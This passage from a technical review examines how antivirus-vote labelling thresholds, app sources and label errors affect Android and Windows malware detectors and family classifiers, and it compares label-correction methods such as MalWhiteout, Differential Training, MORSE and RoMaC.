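To isolate the effect of the threshold, Chow and colleagues rebuilt both datasets with new malware at thresholds of 2, 4 and 15. They kept the number of apps per month the same and used only apps that AndroZoo had already collected when the original datasets appeared. They sampled each version three times. The table gives HCC's AUT over the whole test period and, for APIGraph, also over the last 18 months. The "±" figures show the variation across the three samples.

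| Threshold | APIGraph | APIGraph, last 18 months | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 15 | 0.84 (original) | 0.84 (original) | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| *t* = 4 | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.46 (original) |
| *t* = 2 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.02 |

The threshold affects the scores but explains little of the difference between the datasets. The scores on the original versions differ by 0.38. When both datasets use the same threshold, the difference is 0.34 at *t* = 15, 0.37 at *t* = 4 and 0.32 at *t* = 2. Chow and colleagues found no statistically significant change on Transcendent at either new threshold. On APIGraph, only *t* = 2 clearly lowered the score over the whole period, although the effect was larger in the last 18 months.

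The original APIGraph and its rebuilt versions differ in more than their thresholds, because Chow and colleagues could not get VirusTotal submission dates for every app in AndroZoo and used the dates inside the apps for the rebuild. One month of Transcendent contains only 75 apps. Without that month, the score at *t* = 15 is 0.56, but with a variation of 0.13 between samples.

The source of the apps has a much larger effect. Almost all of APIGraph's benign apps are from Google Play, while 82% of its malware is from VirusShare, an archive of malicious files. A detector can do well on such a dataset by recognising an app's source. Chow and colleagues tested this with separate collections from Google Play and from other sources. They trained on 20,000 apps and tested on 5,000, of which 10% were malicious in the tests below.

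| HCC's training apps | HCC's test apps | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All from Google Play | All from Google Play | 0.81 |
| All from Google Play | All from other sources | 0.26 |
| Benign from Google Play, malicious from other sources | Same arrangement | 0.94 |
| Benign from Google Play, malicious from other sources | Reversed arrangement | 0.08 |

In the last row, HCC failed almost completely because the source no longer matched the label. APIGraph resembles the arrangement that gave 0.94, so its high scores are probably due more to its mix of sources than to its threshold.

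The effect of the dates is less clear. APIGraph uses the day an app first reached VirusTotal, and Transcendent uses a date stored in the app. Chow and colleagues rebuilt Transcendent from the apps available in 2019 and again from those available in 2025, using the same threshold and covering the same years. In the 2025 version, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families that were already in the training data. AndroZoo had added older apps in the meantime, so the sampling date changed which malware the dataset contained. However, the experiment measured the mix of families, not how the dates affect a detector's score. It also didn't use the detection counts from 2019, so it can't show the effect of older labels.

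### Are strict thresholds safer or just easier?

A strict threshold avoids false alarms but can remove most of the apps labelled malicious. When Haque and colleagues raised the threshold for LAMDA from 4 to 10, they lost 58% of the apps labelled malicious, and 70% at 13. Chow and colleagues recommend *t* = 2 because of losses like these.

The lower scores at *t* = 2 don't show which threshold measures detectors more accurately. Suppose a dataset has 700 malicious apps with at least four detections, and a detector catches 90% of them. Lowering the threshold to 2 adds 300 apps. If all 300 are malware but harder to detect, the detector might catch 60% of them, and its measured detection rate would fall to 81%. The stricter dataset would then have made the detector look too good. The measured rate would also be 81% if 100 of the 300 were harmless and the detector correctly left them alone while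 catching 90% of the other 200, but in that case the looser dataset would make the detector look too bad.

It is also uncertain whether malware with few detections is harder for a learned detector to classify. Haque and colleagues mapped LAMDA's apps so that those with similar features lie close together. Malicious and benign apps overlapped considerably at thresholds of 4 to 6 and were easier to tell apart at 10 or more. The researchers also built ten datasets, each containing all the benign apps and only the malware with one exact number of detections, from 4 to 13. They trained and tested four types of detector on each dataset, and scores were not better where the malware had more detections.

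On test apps from the same years as the training apps, LightGBM had an F1 of 0.85 for malware with exactly four detections and 0.84 for malware with exactly 13. On newer apps, all the detectors did badly and did not improve steadily as the number of detections rose. Haque and colleagues conclude that changes in malware over time, and the imbalance between malicious and benign apps, hurt these detectors more than noisy labels do.

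The falling share of malware at higher detection counts could hide an effect on F1. LAMDA has about 45,000 apps with exactly four detections but only about 12,400 with exactly 12, while the number of benign apps stays at 638,475. Malware therefore falls from 6.6% to 1.9% of the apps, which lowers precision and F1 even if the malware is easier to recognise. The detectors also have fewer malicious examples to learn from. But ROC AUC, which isn't affected by the share of malware in the test, also changed little, so this can be only part of the explanation. The experiment also stops at 13 detections, so it doesn't cover the more widely recognised malware in APIGraph.

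Only reference labels for apps with two or three detections could show how many of those apps are harmless. In the meantime, researchers can report detection rates separately for malware with few, moderate and many detections. LAMDA stores each app's detection count, so its users can do this without new scans.

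## Detectors trained on wrong labels

Wrong labels in a training set change what a detector learns, and therefore how well it protects its users, while wrong labels in a test set change only its measured score. To measure the effect of wrong training labels, researchers train one copy of a detector on good labels and another on wrong ones, then test both on labels they trust.

The damage depends on how many training labels are wrong, and also on which files they belong to.

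### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Suppose a training set has ten malware families of 100 files each, and 100 of the 1,000 files are mislabelled as benign. If the errors are random, about 90 files in each family have correct labels. Files in a family resemble one another, so the detector will probably still learn that all ten families are malicious. If all 100 errors are in one family, the error rate is still 10%, but the detector learns that this family is harmless and misses its future variants.

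Engine labels tend to be wrong for groups of similar files. Vendors may miss most of a new malware family's files until they recognise the family, so many of its early labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that disguised harmless programs set off the same heuristics in many engines, so these programs get malicious labels. Adware families can end up in either class, depending on the vendors' policies. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Under Siege* that people can also corrupt engine-derived labels on purpose, which harms the detectors trained on them.

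The errors can also be concentrated in one class. *Android Malware Detection with Weak Ground Truth Data* is based on the observation that a malicious label is much more reliable than a benign one. Its method therefore learns from malicious and unlabelled apps, without assuming that apps labelled benign are harmless.

Malicious labels can be unstable if one detection is enough to assign them (*t* = 1). Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *MalWhiteout* (2022), rescanned 876,234 Google Play apps that had at least one detection in AndroZoo's stored results. By August 2021, 34% of them had no detections, so at *t* = 1 their labels would have changed from malicious to benign.

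Error rates in family labels can vary widely between families. In *From Grim Reality to Practical Solution* (2023), Wu, Guo and colleagues used a set of 6,674 Windows programs. At least three experienced analysts had examined each malicious file. Where antivirus vendors disagreed with the analysts about a file's family, Wu and colleagues replaced the correct label with one of the vendors' alternatives. This made about 14% of the labels wrong overall, but 0.2% for the WannaCry family and 75% for Gamarue.

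### Experiments with random flips

In the simplest experiment, researchers flip a random share of the training labels, so they know exactly which ones they changed. Xu, Li and Deng, in *Differential Training* (2021), did this with three Android detectors, and Wang and colleagues also used three. Each team included Drebin and developed a method for correcting the labels. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, with about 10% of the training labels flipped and the test labels unchanged.

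| Detector | Malware in dataset | Original labels | 10% flipped | After correction | Correction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAC | 49% | 97.7 | 89.0 | 97.2 | Differential Training |
| Drebin | 4% | 93.3 | 73.2 | 84.4 | Differential Training |
| DeepRefiner | 57% | 93.6 | 91.4 | 93.4 | Differential Training |
| Drebin | 50% | 97.0 | 94.6 | 96.3 | MalWhiteout |
| CSBD | 50% | 95.4 | 86.1 | 92.8 | MalWhiteout |
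| MalScan | 50% | 95.4 | 92.5 | 93.9 | MalWhiteout |

Drebin lost 20 points in one study and fewer than three in the other. The share of malware in the training data probably explains much of this difference. The first study trained on about 4,450 malicious apps and 98,760 benign ones. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels moved roughly 9,600 harmless apps into the malicious class and left about 4,000 malicious apps there, so about 70% of the apps labelled malicious were harmless. In the other study's balanced dataset, the same rate of flipping made only about 10% of the malicious class harmless.

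Engine votes are unlikely to produce such a training set, because they would have to mislabel a tenth of all harmless apps as malware. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, engines raised almost no false alarms on plain harmless programs.

Xu and colleagues chose to flip 10% of the labels because a similar share of labels on VirusTotal had changed over the years. But for the SDAC and DeepRefiner datasets, they first removed the apps whose labels had changed, then flipped the labels of randomly chosen apps among the rest. The experiment on these datasets therefore reproduces the approximate share of unstable labels but excludes the apps that had them.

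Researchers still describe label noise mainly by its rate. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector at noise levels from 10% to 80%. The method updates the detector as new files arrive and retrains it on a store of earlier examples so that it does not forget them. To limit the effect of wrong labels, the method waits for a fixed time before adding new files to the store.

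A noise level does not show which files have wrong labels, or whether those labels will improve. SEED's delay can help with malware that engines start to detect during the wait, but not with malware they never detect. The upper noise levels are also far from ordinary practice. With two classes, noise above 50% means most labels are wrong, so reversing every label would give a better dataset.

### Labels from expert reports

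*AndroTruth* allows a test using the labelling errors that engines actually make. Its creators accepted a technical report only if it named a malware family, identified the files by hash and gave enough detail for them to check the attribution. When several reports covered the same file, they compared the names and the behaviour described. They discarded four files whose reports conflicted, including one that Kaspersky had assigned to the family Youzicheng and IBM had assigned to Cookiethief.

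The dataset contains 8,172 malicious apps from 187 families, based on 276 reports published between February 2016 and November 2025. It has no benign apps, so it tests whether a classifier names the right family, not whether a detector can tell malicious apps from benign ones.

Engines detect some of these families much less than others. The ten least-detected families average between 13 and 22 detections per app. RelayNFC apps have 12 to 14 detections each, so they would be labelled malicious under LAMDA's threshold of 4 but excluded under APIGraph's threshold of 15. Counts also vary within families, from 3 to 33 for Necro apps and from 0 to 44 for Gigabud apps.

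However, AVClass2, the successor to AVClass, found malicious detections for all but 37 (0.45%) of the apps in the dataset. The number may be this low partly because antivirus companies wrote many of the reports that the dataset's makers used to choose the files. The errors in the following experiments are therefore mostly wrong family names rather than malware labelled benign.

### Training on one engine or on combined names

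The researchers compared the expert labels with those from Kaspersky's engine, AVClass2 and ClarAVy. They then trained two family classifiers, AndMFC and Meta-MAMC, on each set of labels and tested every resulting classifier against the expert labels. They left out families with fewer than five apps.

The table gives the results for AndMFC. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each family, so a rare family counts as much as a common one. Cluster-F1 measures whether the classifier groups apps from the same family together, regardless of the family names it assigns.

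| Training labels | Names that differ from the experts' | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Cluster-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reports | none | 96.7% | 90.2% | 97.0% |
| Kaspersky | 55.2% | 43.5% | 20.4% | 76.3% |
| AVClass2 | 42.5% | 54.5% | 29.9% | 82.5% |
| ClarAVy | 37.1% | 59.7% | 34.4% | 86.2% |

Meta-MAMC's scores were within three percentage points of these. The classifiers were about as accurate as their training labels. ClarAVy's names match the experts' on 62.9% of the apps it names, and the classifier trained on those names was right on 59.7% of the test apps. That classifier seems to have learned ClarAVy's mistakes along with its correct names.

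Combining more tools does not necessarily expose these mistakes. AVClass2 and ClarAVy both named a family for 7,243 apps. They agreed on the experts' name for 55.7% of these and on the same wrong name for 25.4%, so they were wrong in almost a third of the cases where they agreed. Both often labelled Ghostclicker apps as Hiddad, and both confused the banking malware Godfather with its ancestor Cerberus.

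Some of these differences are in naming. Kaspersky often uses the name "Agent", which is vague but does not confuse one specific family with another. Vendors may also disagree about where an old family ends and its descendants begin. These naming differences help explain why cluster-F1 fell much less than macro-F1.

ClarAVy's confidence scores help with grouping but not much with naming. The researchers kept only the 2,662 apps with a score of at least 0.6, about a third of the dataset, and trained AndMFC on them separately with ClarAVy's labels and with the experts' labels. Cluster-F1 was 97.7% with ClarAVy's labels and 98.1% with the experts', but macro-F1 was 52.2% with ClarAVy's and 92.3% with the experts'.

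The expert labels have weaknesses too. The AndroTruth paper acknowledges that analysts may use the same antivirus tools as everyone else, and that their reports may favour prominent attacks. The reports can also come too late for a detector in use, since 28% of the apps had a report only more than a year after they were first submitted to VirusTotal.

### Whether the rate or the pattern does the damage

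The classifiers could have done badly simply because so many labels were wrong. To test this, the researchers took the apps that each source had named and trained on four versions of their labels:

- the expert labels
- expert labels with random errors, at the same overall rate as the source's errors
- expert labels with errors at that rate, but with wrong names drawn from the source's usual confusions
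- the source's real labels

The table gives AndMFC's accuracy against the expert labels.

| Source | Expert labels | Random errors | Usual confusions | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 96.8% | 81.4% | 54.2% | 44.5% |
| AVClass2 | 96.7% | 86.0% | 79.8% | 56.6% |
| ClarAVy | 96.8% | 88.1% | 84.6% | 62.2% |

The error rate explains only part of the loss in accuracy. With ClarAVy, random errors lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, while the real labels lowered it by about 35. With Meta-MAMC, the real labels also lowered accuracy more than random errors did in every row.

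Kaspersky's row is the most surprising, because the classifier was right on 81% of apps after training on labels that were mostly wrong. Suppose 55 of a family's 100 apps get wrong names. If the wrong names are random, they are spread over more than a hundred families, and the 45 correct labels are still by far the largest group. But if all 55 apps are called "Agent", the wrong name is more common than the correct one.

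Artificial errors that mimic a source's usual confusions still harm detectors less than the source's real labels do. AndroTruth suggests that differences in family definitions and aliases cause the remaining difference. Another likely cause is that real errors are concentrated in certain families. The artificial errors match the source's overall error rate, so they probably leave some correct labels in almost every family, while a real source may mislabel nearly every app in one family and none in another.

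These numbers do not apply directly to malware detection. A detector has only two labels, so random errors can't be spread over many wrong names, and a majority of wrong labels would mislead it. But a family whose files all have the same wrong label is a problem in both tasks. In the closest test of real label errors in detection, Miller and colleagues measured a 19-point loss when they trained on the labels available at the time instead of the final ones.

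### How MalWhiteout looks for wrong labels

Methods for noise-tolerant training try to learn from a dataset without knowing which labels are wrong. They usually look for files whose labels don't fit what a model has learned from the rest. MalWhiteout applies a general technique called confident learning to Android apps:

1. It divides the apps into five parts and trains three detectors (Drebin, CSBD and MalScan) on four of them. Each detector estimates the probability that each app in the fifth part is malicious. MalWhiteout repeats this until every app has estimates from detectors that did not train on it.
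2. A logistic regression combines the three estimates into one probability.
3. For each label, MalWhiteout calculates the average probability of that label among the apps that have it. This average is the cut-off for a confident prediction.
4. It marks a label as suspicious if the prediction for the opposite label reaches that label's cut-off.
5. It groups apps by developer, mainly using the digital signatures on the apps. If more than two-thirds of a developer's apps have the same label, it treats the remaining labels as errors.
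6. It flips the labels that it considers wrong.

Suppose the detectors give the apps labelled malicious an average probability of 0.85 of being malicious. MalWhiteout would flag the label of a "benign" app as suspect if the detectors gave that app a probability of 0.93. It would not flag one given 0.60, although the detectors rate that app as more likely malicious than benign.

Using several detectors to find wrong labels reduces false alarms. In a trial with 10% of labels flipped at random, 989 labels were flagged by both Drebin and CSBD, and 98% of these were wrong. Of the 500 labels that only one of them flagged, 34% were wrong.

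The method depends on the other labels being mostly right. If every file from a new family is labelled benign, the detectors learn from its other members that the family is harmless and give each file a low probability of being malicious, so the wrong labels don't look suspicious. The developer check can make this worse, because a malicious developer's other apps may all have the same wrong label.

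### Random flips compared with real VirusTotal errors

Wang and colleagues tested MalWhiteout on 5,794 malicious apps identified from experts' reports and similar sources, and 5,800 apps with no detections in three VirusTotal scans. They first flipped labels at random, then labelled the apps using various thresholds for the number of engines detecting them, which produced real errors on malware that few engines detected.

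They also ran Differential Training on the same data. This method trains two neural networks with the same design, one on all the apps and one on a small random sample. After every pass through the data, it records each sampled app's loss, which measures how far a network's prediction is from the label. Thirteen algorithms then vote on which apps have unusual loss histories. The method flips the label of each such app with a probability of 50%, draws a new sample and repeats until its estimate of the noise settles.

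| Source of the errors | Wrong labels at first | Left after MalWhiteout | Left after Differential Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random flips | 1,160 | 72 | 527 |
| 30% random flips | 3,480 | 598 | 821 |
| VirusTotal, *t* = 2 | 8 | 4 | 261 |
| VirusTotal, *t* = 5 | 50 | 16 | 308 |
| VirusTotal, *t* = 10 | 137 | 44 | 414 |
| VirusTotal, *t* = 20 | 643 | 270 | 765 |

Differential Training removed many random errors but made VirusTotal labels worse at every threshold. At *t* = 2, it corrected four labels and introduced 257 errors. A likely reason is that it estimates the share of wrong labels as the share of apps on which a network disagrees with the labels. If every label were correct but the network misclassified 3% of the apps, the method would still estimate that 3% of the labels were wrong.

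MalWhiteout was also worse at identifying real errors than random ones. It identified 97% of the wrong labels when 10% of labels were flipped at random, but only 65% of those at *t* = 20. Correcting the labels is a poor substitute for choosing a lower threshold, since 270 errors remained at *t* = 20 after correction, compared with eight at *t* = 2 without it.

The test has two limitations. Wang and colleagues scanned much of the malware years after it appeared, so the labels had far fewer errors than first-day scans would have had. They also chose benign apps with no detections, so the VirusTotal errors include no false alarms. Only the malware labels come from outside the vote count.

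Xu and colleagues used weaker reference labels. They treated a label as correct if it had stayed stable on VirusTotal or if a later check found nothing to contradict it. The good results for Differential Training in the earlier table therefore show that it can correct randomly flipped labels, but not that it can find the engines' mistakes.

### Rare families and suspicious labels

Methods that look for unusual files can mistake rare malware for mislabelled files. Wu and colleagues tested eight general noise-tolerant methods, most developed for images, on their Windows programs. None did better than a plain neural network trained on the wrong labels. The network reached an accuracy of 93.1%, and the eight methods reached between 87.4% and 92.9%.

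The results were worst for Locky, a family with 57 training files, more than half of them mislabelled. The plain network recognised 44% of Locky's test files, and one of the eight methods, Coteaching+, recognised only 2%. Coteaching+ relies on files with low losses, but a network learns rare families slowly, so their correctly labelled files can also have high losses.

Wu and colleagues made artificial datasets from ten BODMAS families to separate these causes. With 30% random label errors and some families 20 times rarer than others, two methods improved accuracy by about two percentage points. With 60% label errors and some families 100 times rarer, no method improved accuracy significantly, and the worst was 47% accurate, compared with 66% for the plain network.

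The paper's own method, MORSE, keeps the labels of the files with the lowest losses within each family, so that rare families retain some labels. It removes the labels from all other files but still trains on them. The network predicts a label for each of these files, and if the prediction's confidence is high enough, the network is trained to predict the same label for an altered copy of the file. MORSE also gives rare families more weight.

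Wu and colleagues report that MORSE outperformed the existing methods on both real and artificial data. Analysts labelled the Windows data. For the Android data, Wu and colleagues treated one engine's labels as noisy and the majority vote of all vendors as correct, so the Android test can't detect mistakes that most vendors share.

In *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) extend this approach with RoMaC. They noticed that a network often mislabels files from rare families even when its confidence is high. RoMaC therefore gives little weight to its own predictions for rare families. It also averages the predictions of six models trained to favour rare families to different degrees.

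Zhang and colleagues tested RoMaC on 11,455 malicious Android apps from 74 families. They used a tool to disguise 30% to 70% of the apps, which they estimate made 20% to 50% of the labels wrong. They report that RoMaC improved on earlier methods by 6% to 20%. These methods included MORSE and MentorMix, the latter being one of the eight that Wu and colleagues had tested.

The comparison has no independent reference, because the family labels come from AVClass. More than a third of the apps came from a collection based on experts' reports, but Zhang and colleagues used AVClass's names for those as well. Disguising an app also changes the features a classifier learns from, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wrong labels.

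Much of RoMaC's gain may have little to do with disguise. The table gives macro-F1 scores for a plain network and RoMaC, both using features based on instruction sequences.

| Disguised apps | Plain network | RoMaC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.658 | 0.794 | 0.136 |
| 70% | 0.442 | 0.528 | 0.086 |

RoMaC's improvement was larger when the researchers had not disguised anything. Its treatment of rare families and its use of six models probably account for much of this improvement, although it may also have corrected some errors in the original AVClass labels.

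### Malware too new for the engines

MORSE and RoMaC assign malware to families. In *Mitigating emergent malware label noise in DNN-based Android malware detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) address the more basic problem of new malware labelled as benign. They found that MalWhiteout works well on random label errors but poorly on mislabelled new malware.

MalCleanse measures the uncertainty of a network's prediction for each app and treats apps with unusually high values as mislabelled, instead of looking for confident disagreement with the label. A network trained mostly on older apps may give an uncertain prediction for a new kind of malware, even if it does not classify the app as malicious.

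In a test where 40.61% of the labels were wrong, MalCleanse found the errors with an F1 of 80.32%, which was 40.9% higher than MalWhiteout's. Li and colleagues report that it reduced the label noise by about 25.25%. This figure is apparently in percentage points, because an F1 of 80% implies a larger relative reduction. If so, roughly 15% of the labels would still be wrong.

Searching for wrong labels produces a larger share of false alarms when few labels are wrong. Suppose a method flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. In a dataset of 10,000 files with 40% wrong labels, it would flag 3,200 wrong labels and 600 correct ones. With 1% wrong labels, it would flag 80 wrong labels and 990 correct ones, so flipping every flagged label would increase the number of errors from 100 to 1,010. An analyst could still use the flags to decide which files to examine first.
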